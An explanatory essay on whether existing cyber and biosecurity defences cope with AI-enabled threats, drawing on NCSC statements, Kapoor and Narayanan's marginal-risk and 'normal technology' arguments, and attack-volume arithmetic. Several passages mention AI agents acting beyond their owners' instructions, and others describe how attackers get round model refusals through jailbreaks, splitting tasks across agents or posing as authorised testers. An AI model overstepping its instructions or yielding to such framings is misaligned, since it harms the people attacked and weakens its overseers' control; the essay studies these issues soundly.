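# Are existing defences enough against AI-enabled threats?

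## What counts as an existing defence, and what it would mean for it to suffice

An AI-enabled threat is a harm that people cause with the help of AI, or that an AI system causes by its own actions. Examples include fraud with a cloned voice and a break-in by a software agent that went further than its owner asked. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how well existing defences work against these threats. Some think AI mostly increases the number of familiar harms, which known measures stop. Others think the speed and volume of those harms create a new problem for defenders, or that some dangers call for controls on the AI itself.

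The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, has made statements that seem to fall on both sides of the question. On 24 November 2026 it said that best practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen in a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. A week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which responds to what the strongest models did in a test against a well-defended simulated network. This second statement concerns what attackers may soon be able to do, whereas the first describes attacks that had already happened, through weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

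An existing defence is a measure that people already knew and used before the AI capability at issue appeared, whether or not everyone applies it. Asking for a code from a phone at login counts, even at a firm that never switched it on. A filter that an AI company builds to catch dangerous requests to its newest model does not, because it arrived with the model. Patching, which means installing updates that fix flaws in software, can be a borderline case. The practice is decades old, but in December the NCSC asked for it "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and that pace would be new for most organisations.

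### The layers of defence

Defences act at different points in an attack, and a single measure rarely has to do the whole job. There are six layers:

- Denying the capability keeps the means of attack out of the attacker's hands. Pharmacies keep some cold remedies behind the counter because people can make methamphetamine from them.
- Hardening the target makes an attempt fail. A deadbolt on a front door does this.
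- Detection alerts somebody that an attack is under way or has already happened, as when a bank sends a text message about an odd payment.
- Response limits the damage while there is still time. The bank blocks the card.
- Recovery puts things back afterwards. A family whose laptop a thief has taken restores its photographs from a backup.
- Deterrence persuades people not to try. Drivers slow down near a speed camera because they expect a fine.

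People who argue about AI also sort measures by where they act. Upstream controls limit the AI itself, for example through built-in refusals, restricted access or a delayed release. Downstream defences, such as email filters, act where the harm would land. Denial can happen at either end. A model may refuse to explain how to make a virus, and a company that makes DNA to order may refuse to fill the order. Upstream controls are weakest on open-weight models because anyone can download and run them, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor enforce their safeguards.

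Baseline security is the set of standard measures that security agencies already recommend across the layers, including patching software, requiring strong logins, keeping backups and exposing fewer systems to the internet. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, so it recommends monitoring, a response plan and a way to recover data on top of minimum standards. These measures are meant to provide resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt.

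The layers matter for judging whether a defence suffices, because an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. They also matter for interpreting experiments, which may not test every layer. Testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that human or AI attackers try to break into. The range behind the NCSC's December statement belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team and nobody responding to incidents, as Zorz (2026) noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Such a test mainly measures hardening and doesn't show whether an alert security team would have removed the intruder.

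### What AI does to threats

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave an early account of how AI changes the attacks that these layers have to defend against. Writing well before chatbots were common, they expected that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and alter the typical character of threats unless adequate defences developed.

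Threats expand because AI systems can be efficient and scalable. Brundage and colleagues call a system efficient if it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Efficiency lets more people carry out an attack, scalability lets existing attackers strike far more often, and both make it worth going after victims who were once too much trouble. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one person and writes a message to fit, often posing as a friend or colleague. It works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between a few good messages and many bad ones. Automation eases that trade-off, and the fraudster may not even need to speak the victim's language. The NCSC took a similar view of hacking in *The impact of AI on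 cyber threat* (2026), judging AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

New threats arise because AI can do things that people cannot and because AI systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. AI can, for example, steer every drone in a large swarm or convincingly reproduce a stranger's voice. As for weaknesses, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can stop a self-driving car from recognising it, even though a person still would. Attackers have more of these weaknesses to exploit as organisations hand more work to AI systems. These systems now include AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction at each step.

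Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to change in character, becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Attribution matters for deterrence because people who expect to stay anonymous, and who never have to face the victim, may be willing to do things they would otherwise avoid.

The boundary between an expanded threat and a new one is blurry. Con artists were phoning people and pretending to be relatives long before anyone could clone a voice. Brundage and colleagues class voice imitation as a new threat because most people cannot do it. It could also be called an old fraud in which victims can no longer tell that the voice is wrong. The label matters less than the fact that victims were relying on recognising the voice.

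### How much risk AI adds

Whether a threat is old or new does not settle how much worse AI makes it. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what the same attackers could already do with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it. They wrote about open-weight models, and compared them with closed models and with older technology such as web search, but the procedure carries over to AI in general. It has six steps:

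1. Identify the threat: who would attack, with what resources and by what method.
2. Establish the existing risk, as it stands without the models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could meet the added risk, by adapting old measures or building new ones.
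6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps separate a defence already in place from one that people could put in place. Step four also distinguishes marginal risk from uplift, which is the measured improvement in what a person can do with AI over what they can do without it. An AI model might make a fraudster much better at writing emails but still add little risk if the filter catches the emails no matter who wrote them.

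Kapoor and colleagues apply all six steps to automated vulnerability detection. The threat is that lone hackers, small groups or states use software to search other software for flaws. This risk already existed, because attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Attackers also had a built-in advantage, since they need only one flaw that works while a defender has to deal with all of them. Firms already defended themselves by layering their protections so that one hole did not open everything, running the same search tools on their own products, and paying "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws.

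For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence in early 2024 that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws in code. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. Closed models did not look much safer, because honest programmers also search code for flaws every day, and a company that monitors its users cannot easily tell them from criminals. The outlook for ease of defence was encouraging, since language models could extend the reach of fuzzing tools and watch running systems for signs of attack, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do.

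The judgement that the marginal risk was low rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the offence–defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) would not change dramatically as models improved.

Much of this has since changed. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reported that a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The British NCSC has described attackers running hacking software on cheap open models, which is close to the evidence that was missing in 2024. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon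 is right, the assumption about the balance between attackers and defenders no longer holds, at least for now. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated that assumption explicitly, we can tell which part of the argument needs redoing.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to sexual images made of people without their consent and reached the opposite answer, finding considerable marginal risk. Users could tune open models to depict a particular person, the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and no one could take back copies of them. The remaining option was to act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

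The framework covers known kinds of threat but, as Kapoor and colleagues say, not dangers that nobody has thought of. It also depends on evidence that tends to arrive late. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk.

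### Two senses of "suffice"

A defence can suffice without stopping every attack. Spam filters have always let some fraud through, and people still use email. A reasonable standard is that the defence keeps the added risk from AI tolerable, which is far stricter for an engineered epidemic than for a stolen card number.

Even with the standard fixed, "existing defences suffice" can mean two things. It can mean that a defence would stop the attack if applied properly, or that it suffices as applied by real organisations, with their old machines, small budgets and slow approvals. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the gap with a fictional scenario in which patching would suffice if applied but falls badly short in practice. A criminal group uses AI to find exploits and spreads ransomware called WannaLaugh. Fully patched operating systems and browsers mostly resist it, but most older phones,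 laptops and household gadgets do not, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to get their data back.

The NCSC's recent warnings are mostly about how well organisations apply existing defences. According to Martin, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated. In an assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

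Each sense requires different evidence. An experiment on a well-defended target can show whether a measure would work. Showing whether it works as applied requires incident records and figures on how many organisations have adopted it and how fast. A measure can therefore succeed in an experiment while many real attacks still get through, and successful attacks on systems where it was neglected don't prove that it is useless.

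Nearly any defence would suffice in the "if applied" sense, though, given generous enough assumptions about how it is applied. If patching stops an attack only when every hospital installs every update within the hour, it is not much of a defence, because almost nobody can carry it out. A large volume of cases can also make a defence impractical. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police, whose methods may work well on any single case. Anyone who claims that a defence would suffice should therefore specify the staff, money and speed they are assuming.

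### What a defence relies on

Every defence depends on some fact about attackers or their tools, often one that nobody had reason to write down. Testing a defence means identifying that fact and checking whether AI makes it untrue. Five such facts come up repeatedly.

| What the defence relies on | A defence that relies on it | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce attackers | A fraud team that investigates each suspicious payment by hand | More people can attack, and each can attack more often |
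| Slow attacks | Installing updates once a month | Attackers find a flaw and build an exploit before the update goes in |
| Recognisable content | A filter that matches known scam messages, or a parent who knows a child's voice | Every message is different, and the voice sounds right |
| Hard-to-get materials | Checks on orders for DNA | AI cannot supply the material, but it might help a buyer get round the check |
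| An adversary who fears punishment | Criminal law | Attackers are harder to trace, and an AI agent acting on its own has no prison sentence to fear |

Some defences rely on none of these. An unplugged backup disk will restore a company's files after an AI-run attack just as it would after a burglary or a flood. Other defences lose only part of what they relied on, and other layers then have to compensate for the loss.

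The answer can also differ within a single measure. Once installed, a patch closes the flaw to both human and machine attackers, regardless of their number or speed. In the days between the patch's release and its installation, the organisation is relying on attackers being slow.

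## The view that AI scales up familiar harms and known defences answer them

Some researchers and security officials think that AI mostly makes familiar attacks more common, and that known defences would deal with these attacks if organisations applied them properly. The fullest statement of this view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Both also worked on the six-step framework for marginal risk.

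They use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and to remain a tool that people control, without "drastic policy interventions". Their optimism about attacks does not depend on this slow pace. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, points out that an attacker can use a new tool without the reorganisation that slows a company down. The paper replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but thought AI dangerous enough to justify restrictions on what companies release. Their case about misuse rests on the offence–defence balance and on how far investment can shift it.

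### Why refusals cannot do most of the work

Many people see alignment, which here means training a model to refuse harmful requests, as the main defence against misuse. Users have often got round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but argued that much misuse doesn't need them, because the harm depends on facts outside the model.

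Suppose a criminal wants to break into a large company through one of its employees. The criminal searches social media for an employee who has posted a lot of personal information, has a model write that person a convincing email, and then uses the employee's stolen password to get into the company's accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept for using a stolen password, but it is true of writing the email, which may say only that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a link. The page behind the link steals the password, and the attacker never shows that page to the model. A developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including honest marketing emails that look much the same.

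The same difficulty arises with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concern ordinary laboratory biology. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards, which may work better than lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

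A developer could try to solve this by giving the model more information about its users so that it could judge their intentions. Kapoor and Narayanan think that would make matters worse. It would violate the security principle of least privilege, that a program should have access only to what its task requires, and would expose a great deal of personal data to theft.

Proponents of this view see some use for safeguards at the model level. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Refusals also deter casual wrongdoers. A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse across an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, which is far easier than judging a single prompt as it arrives.

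The phishing argument is strongest when the attacker coordinates the operation and gives the model one step at a time. An AI agent that runs the whole operation has much more of the context, so its developer has a better chance of training it to refuse. But attackers can respond by splitting the job among several agents or presenting it as an authorised security test. The problem remains, though it looks less absolute than it did in 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan called it inherent and unlikely to be fixable.

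### Defences where the harm would land

If training a model to refuse cannot separate good uses from bad ones, the main defences must come from elsewhere. Against phishing, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. These measures work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message, and engineers have spent decades improving them against human attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders should strengthen them for AI but need not change the basic approach. That means finding and fixing flaws faster to counter hacking, and controlling materials and checking orders to counter biological weapons.

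They extend the argument to AI systems that act against their users' intentions, because a well-protected power station is harder to break into whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Downstream measures can also help with harms that nobody predicted, which matters because predictions about AI have been poor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a sequel from September 2025, notes that some harmful effects of chatbots on users' mental health surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had forecast had not materialised by then.

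Fraud figures are a reason for caution about the phishing example. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters tested about half a dozen popular chatbots and found it easy to plan and carry out a persuasive scam with them, which fits the claim that refusals are unreliable. But Reuters also cites FBI data in which phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over rose more than eight-fold in a year. It is unclear from the data how many of the messages came from AI, or whether the victims had good filters. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that filters do more good than limits on writing emails would, which could be true even if a great deal of fraud still gets through.

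### The trouble with a single chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan use the term nonproliferation for policies that try to keep most people from getting dangerous AI capabilities. They call such policies brittle because all the protection depends on controlling access to the model. Resilience spreads protection across society, so a failure in one place matters less.

Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons. It took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but the inspectors had a physical material to control, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The core techniques are common knowledge, and in their 2026 essay they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

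The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which might seem to offer the kind of control over AI that uranium offers over nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ. But they doubt that it does much to contain a capability, because people abroad can download open-weight models or pay to use the best closed ones over the internet.

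A government serious about containment would therefore have to go further, by restricting open-weight models, limiting online access to capable ones and deciding which new models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan object that these rules restrict people who have harmed nobody and take useful tools away from defenders, while determined attackers train their own models. They also expect supporters to demand stricter rules as models improve, and ask them to state in advance where they would stop. The policy might also fail suddenly, because one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could make the capability widely available in a society that had neglected its other defences.

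All this counts against relying on upstream control alone. It does not show that such control is worthless, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that it is. They think testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. There is still disagreement about how much a few extra months would help, which depends on what defenders do with them.

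### Fuzzers, bomb recipes and encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence is the fuzzer. For years, fuzzers and symbolic execution engines, which analyse the different paths a program could take, have found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they did not favour attackers, because security teams had them too, along with fuller access to their own software, and the security industry paid for much of the work on them. Fuzzing became a standard way to find flaws and fix them before attackers could use them. Google has since added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that language models bring real improvements, but ask why these should call for extraordinary measures when the earlier, larger improvement did not.

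The other two precedents concern attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by sharing such instructions. The US government also placed export controls on encryption software, proposed that encryption products include a backdoor for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

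These two cases support less than the first. Encryption mainly protects people, so lifting the controls on it strengthened defenders, and we can learn little from that about tools that mainly help attackers. The bomb-making bill shows that legislators drew back from a broad ban, but not how many attacks such a ban would have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention an opposite case, in which Americans accepted a large expansion of government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. They conclude only that drastic restriction should not be the automatic response to a new technology. The evidence for the stronger claim, that defenders can gain the advantage when everyone has the same powerful tool, comes mostly from the fuzzers.

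### The investment that the view calls for

Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They recall that attackers had the advantage for a time on the early internet, when worms spread between machines and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They say government action to improve security could plausibly have reduced the damage. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now because their defences are weak.

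They want these organisations to have what technology companies already have, including AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient; through it, Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software. For biology, they propose better screening of orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises that expose gaps in the other checks by having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI.

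Most of the cost of downstream defences would fall on people who did not build the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They thought developers had a moral duty to bear part of it, but that no legal tool existed to make them.

The latest version of the argument gives institutions a larger role. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because the 2025 essay already counted transformative technologies as normal. They chart the debate by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that delay its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the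 potential seriously. People who want to preserve institutions as they are take only the bottlenecks seriously. The three writers take both seriously and have founded a research organisation to work on that basis.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond alignment and nonproliferation. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and write that institutions need "serious reforms". In their view, existing defences fall short, mostly because they lack money and organisation, but the measures that would fill the gap are of familiar kinds.

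### The NCSC's version

The NCSC's leaders have reached a similar position through dealing with break-ins. In a speech reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne said the danger comes from long-tolerated weaknesses rather than new kinds of attack. He blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", by which he meant delaying upgrades and running systems past the end of their supported life. According to the annual report he was launching, even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

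Horne had made the same complaint earlier in the year in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. Horne said that too many significant incidents were still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".

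The phrase "long-tolerated weaknesses" covers two different problems. An organisation that ignores an available patch is neglecting a defence it already has. But some flaws go unnoticed for years, and no patch exists until someone finds them. AI is exposing many of these. Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The known defence against such flaws is to search for them, but this protects people only if defenders find the flaw, and users install the fix, before attackers exploit it.

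The NCSC thinks defenders should be able to win that race because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but it says this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. The Record noted that the agency had spent a decade telling organisations to manage cyber risk, whereas its chief executive, Horne, now describes security as a "contest" to be fought. An organisation might reasonably have kept an old server when few attackers were likely to look for it, but it needs to reconsider that decision if somebody is always looking.

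Horne's claim is only about computer security. An official could fully agree with it and still want controls on models that help people make pathogens.

### Whether governments will do their part

Kapoor and Narayanan's programme needs legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to run early-warning systems and pass what they learn to many hospitals and town halls. Their own account of the US government, which they describe as hobbled by veto points and procedure, gives little reason to expect this. As of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures their opponents also support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers. Britain has had a related problem with private companies. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that commercial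 incentives to do so were too weak.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nonproliferation also depends on governments, and would demand more of them over time because the restrictions would need constant tightening as models spread. Politicians are drawn to it because a president can act against a few AI companies without waiting for Congress. But the restrictions would do nothing to improve a hospital's poor defences. Better policymaking is hard to achieve, but it would also help with future technologies.

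Martin describes a pilot project in which the British government used AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The NCSC plans a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and has £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The government also intends to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. The two spending programmes are for finding weaknesses and blocking attacks, so organisations will still have to pay to replace the old systems that Horne complained about.

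The reply is a good one if governments must choose between resilience and nonproliferation. If they can do some of each, their slowness is also a reason to use upstream controls, which might delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months. The longer governments take to strengthen schools and hospitals, the more those places would gain from that delay.

### Tools that no longer need a skilled user

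The comparison with fuzzers has a different weakness, which is that fuzzers were "superhuman" only at finding flaws, and that is just part of an attack. Once a fuzzer has made a program fail, somebody still has to work out why, judge whether the failure can be exploited, write the exploit and carry out the attack. Anyone could download a fuzzer, but few people had the skill to do much harm with one. An AI agent can take on the later steps as well, and to the extent that it does them reliably, defenders lose the protection they got from a shortage of skilled attackers.

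Kapoor and Narayanan give a partial answer in their remarks about the early internet, when teenagers did serious damage. Companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, automating their testing, patching more quickly and offering bug bounties. The response did not involve restricting access to computers. Defenders have therefore faced a large population of amateur attackers before.

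Agents can also make up for defenders' lack of skill. A school with no security staff could never have made much use of a fuzzer, but it might be able to use an agent that searches its network and explains what to fix. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund this kind of help. It works only if the school can act on the advice, which may be impossible on a machine that no longer gets updates.

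Agents also differ from fuzzers in that they might go beyond their instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that human oversight and downstream defences can handle this too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough.

The early internet also recovered from its attacks only after the harm was done, and the worms alone had caused billions of dollars in damage. A society can learn from broken websites and stolen data in this way, but an engineered epidemic would do too much harm. The history of software therefore offers little reassurance about biological attacks, and the case for existing defences against them has to rest on how hard it is to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

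## The view that speed and volume turn familiar attacks into a new defensive problem

People can accept that AI mostly produces familiar attacks and still doubt that familiar defences will cope. Many of those defences date from a time when attackers were few and slow, and each attack took a skilled person hours. A defence that dealt well with ten attempts a month may fail against ten thousand, even if they are all of a known kind. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* has this idea in its title, though the agency's leaders mostly stress the weaknesses and the need to fix them. Other writers put more weight on the speed and think it changes what counts as an adequate defence.

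### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each of n attempts to break into an organisation succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Take an organisation whose defences stop 999 attempts out of every 1,000, so that p is 0.1%:

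| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The defences are equally good in every row, but the organisation goes from probably safe to almost certain to suffer a break-in. The risk is roughly n × p as long as n × p is small. To keep the risk at 9.5% while attempts increase a hundredfold, the organisation would have to cut its failure rate about a hundredfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

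Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, also argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if attackers can launch many more attacks in the same time, defenders must make each one less likely to succeed just to keep the rate of intrusion the same. He reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do. He found the field too varied for a single answer, so he doesn't conclude that AI favours attackers. Some of the arguments for defenders change how the number of attacks affects the rate of intrusion.

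Attackers usually have to get past several defences in a row. If three layers each miss one attempt in ten, and miss independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Two more layers of the same quality would bring that down to one in 100,000, the hundredfold improvement needed in the example. Lohn thinks AI may help organisations run and monitor more layers. The layers have to fail for different reasons, though, because five email filters with the same blind spot are little better than one.

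Repeated attempts also risk exposing the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, whom the defender then shuts out for good. Exposure is ten times as likely as success, so the attacker gets in only about one time in 11, however long they keep trying. Shutting out exposed attackers helps much less against many independent attackers. If ten work separately, the chance that at least one gets in is about 61%. Lohn expects that AI may increase the number of independent attackers a target faces. An attacker who can cheaply set up new accounts and servers after each exposure poses the same problem as many separate attackers.

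### When volume stops mattering

Assuming that attempts are independent obscures the difference between two things a 0.1% success rate can mean. It can mean that every attempt has a small chance of success, as when any one of thousands of scam emails might reach somebody tired or distracted. It can also mean that one organisation in 1,000 has the flaw that an attack requires, in which case repeating the attack on any of the other 999 achieves nothing, because p is zero for them and 1 − (1 − p)^n is therefore zero for every n.

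The best reply from people who think known defences are enough is that removing a weakness works against any number of attackers. A company that deletes an old customer database no longer has to worry about how many people try to steal it. A defender can also limit the number of attempts directly. Lohn gives the example of systems that lock a user out after too many wrong passwords, and suggests that computers could hold up suspicious actions, such as encrypting a whole drive or sending out very large files, until a person approves them. These delays would reduce productivity somewhat.

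Volume weakens defences that depend on people judging each case. Training may teach employees to spot most fraudulent emails but never all of them, so the risk grows with the number of emails. The formula may even understate this risk, because it treats p as fixed. An analyst who can look into each of 20 alerts in a day has to skim or skip most of them when there are 2,000, so p rises with n.

An organisation can rarely get p to zero everywhere, because attackers can choose another way in. Software also keeps changing, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that even security fixes can introduce new flaws. The paper draws on a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

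A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately, with the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defenders fix everything they find. The attackers can use only the flaws they find and the defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attackers have nine to use on average. If each side finds 50%, they have 25. At 90% they are back to nine, and at 100% they have none. Better tools for both sides can therefore make security worse for a while and then much better. But the improvement depends on the defenders fixing what they find, which many organisations do slowly or not at all.

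### Organisations that attackers used to overlook

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that run old software, have few security staff and struggle to follow standard advice. In the 2025 UK government figures they cite, 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

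Many of these firms have got by because attackers focused on other targets. Before AI, most stages of an attack needed skilled people. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers, partly because the software industry paid well for the same skills and the threat of arrest deterred some of the people who remained. Murphy and Stone describe the result as a form of "security by obscurity". Firms that escaped attack one year saw no reason to raise their security budgets the next.

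AI could raise n this sharply by making unprofitable attacks profitable. Suppose an attack on a firm takes $1,000 worth of skilled labour, succeeds one time in 100 and earns $20,000 when it does. The average return is only $200, so attackers don't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable against that firm and thousands like it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the need for supervision, let less skilled people take part and make attackers harder to trace. Each of these changes would expose overlooked firms to attack, even if the methods stayed the same.

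Their paper also explains why such firms may not improve in time even if they know about the danger. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff installed the patch within days but missed one web application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through that application two months later, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, auditors had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had not finished either job.

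Equifax was an obvious target, so its case is evidence about slow organisations rather than overlooked ones. Murphy and Stone think an AI tool that continuously catalogued the company's network would probably have found the forgotten application. They are less hopeful about how soon such tools will reach trailing-edge firms, since each firm has its own mixture of systems and would have to pay to fit the tools to it. Firms tend to spend on security after an attack, and if many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few specialists.

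The paper appeared in August 2025. The rise in attacks came later than the rise in discovered flaws. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but as late as 22 September Martin wrote that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported its "marked rise" two months later. Even if break-ins are cheap, attacks may not be profitable. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000. If attackers still struggle to make money from access, lower costs will add fewer profitable targets than the simple calculation implies.

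### Why defenders cannot automate as freely

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet meet a hundredfold increase in attacks with a hundredfold increase in automated defence. His argument, in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

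Attackers can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. An exploit either works on a particular flaw or it doesn't, and malicious software that gets into a network can report back to its owner. An AI agent can use these signals to decide whether to move on or try something else, so it can make a great many attempts without supervision. Defenders seldom get such a clear signal. If a company adds a firewall rule and no break-in follows, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

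Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may leave the attacker no worse off, but a defender works on live systems that people need. A patch can take down the connection that staff use to work from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's computers and a botched defence that did the same, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Lohn gives the example of the security firm CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries.

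Other delays have nothing to do with how well the AI works. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026), a technology adviser to businesses, lists some that the NCSC mentions: getting the money to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs a system to find time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Heaton notes that buying an AI security product removes none of these delays.

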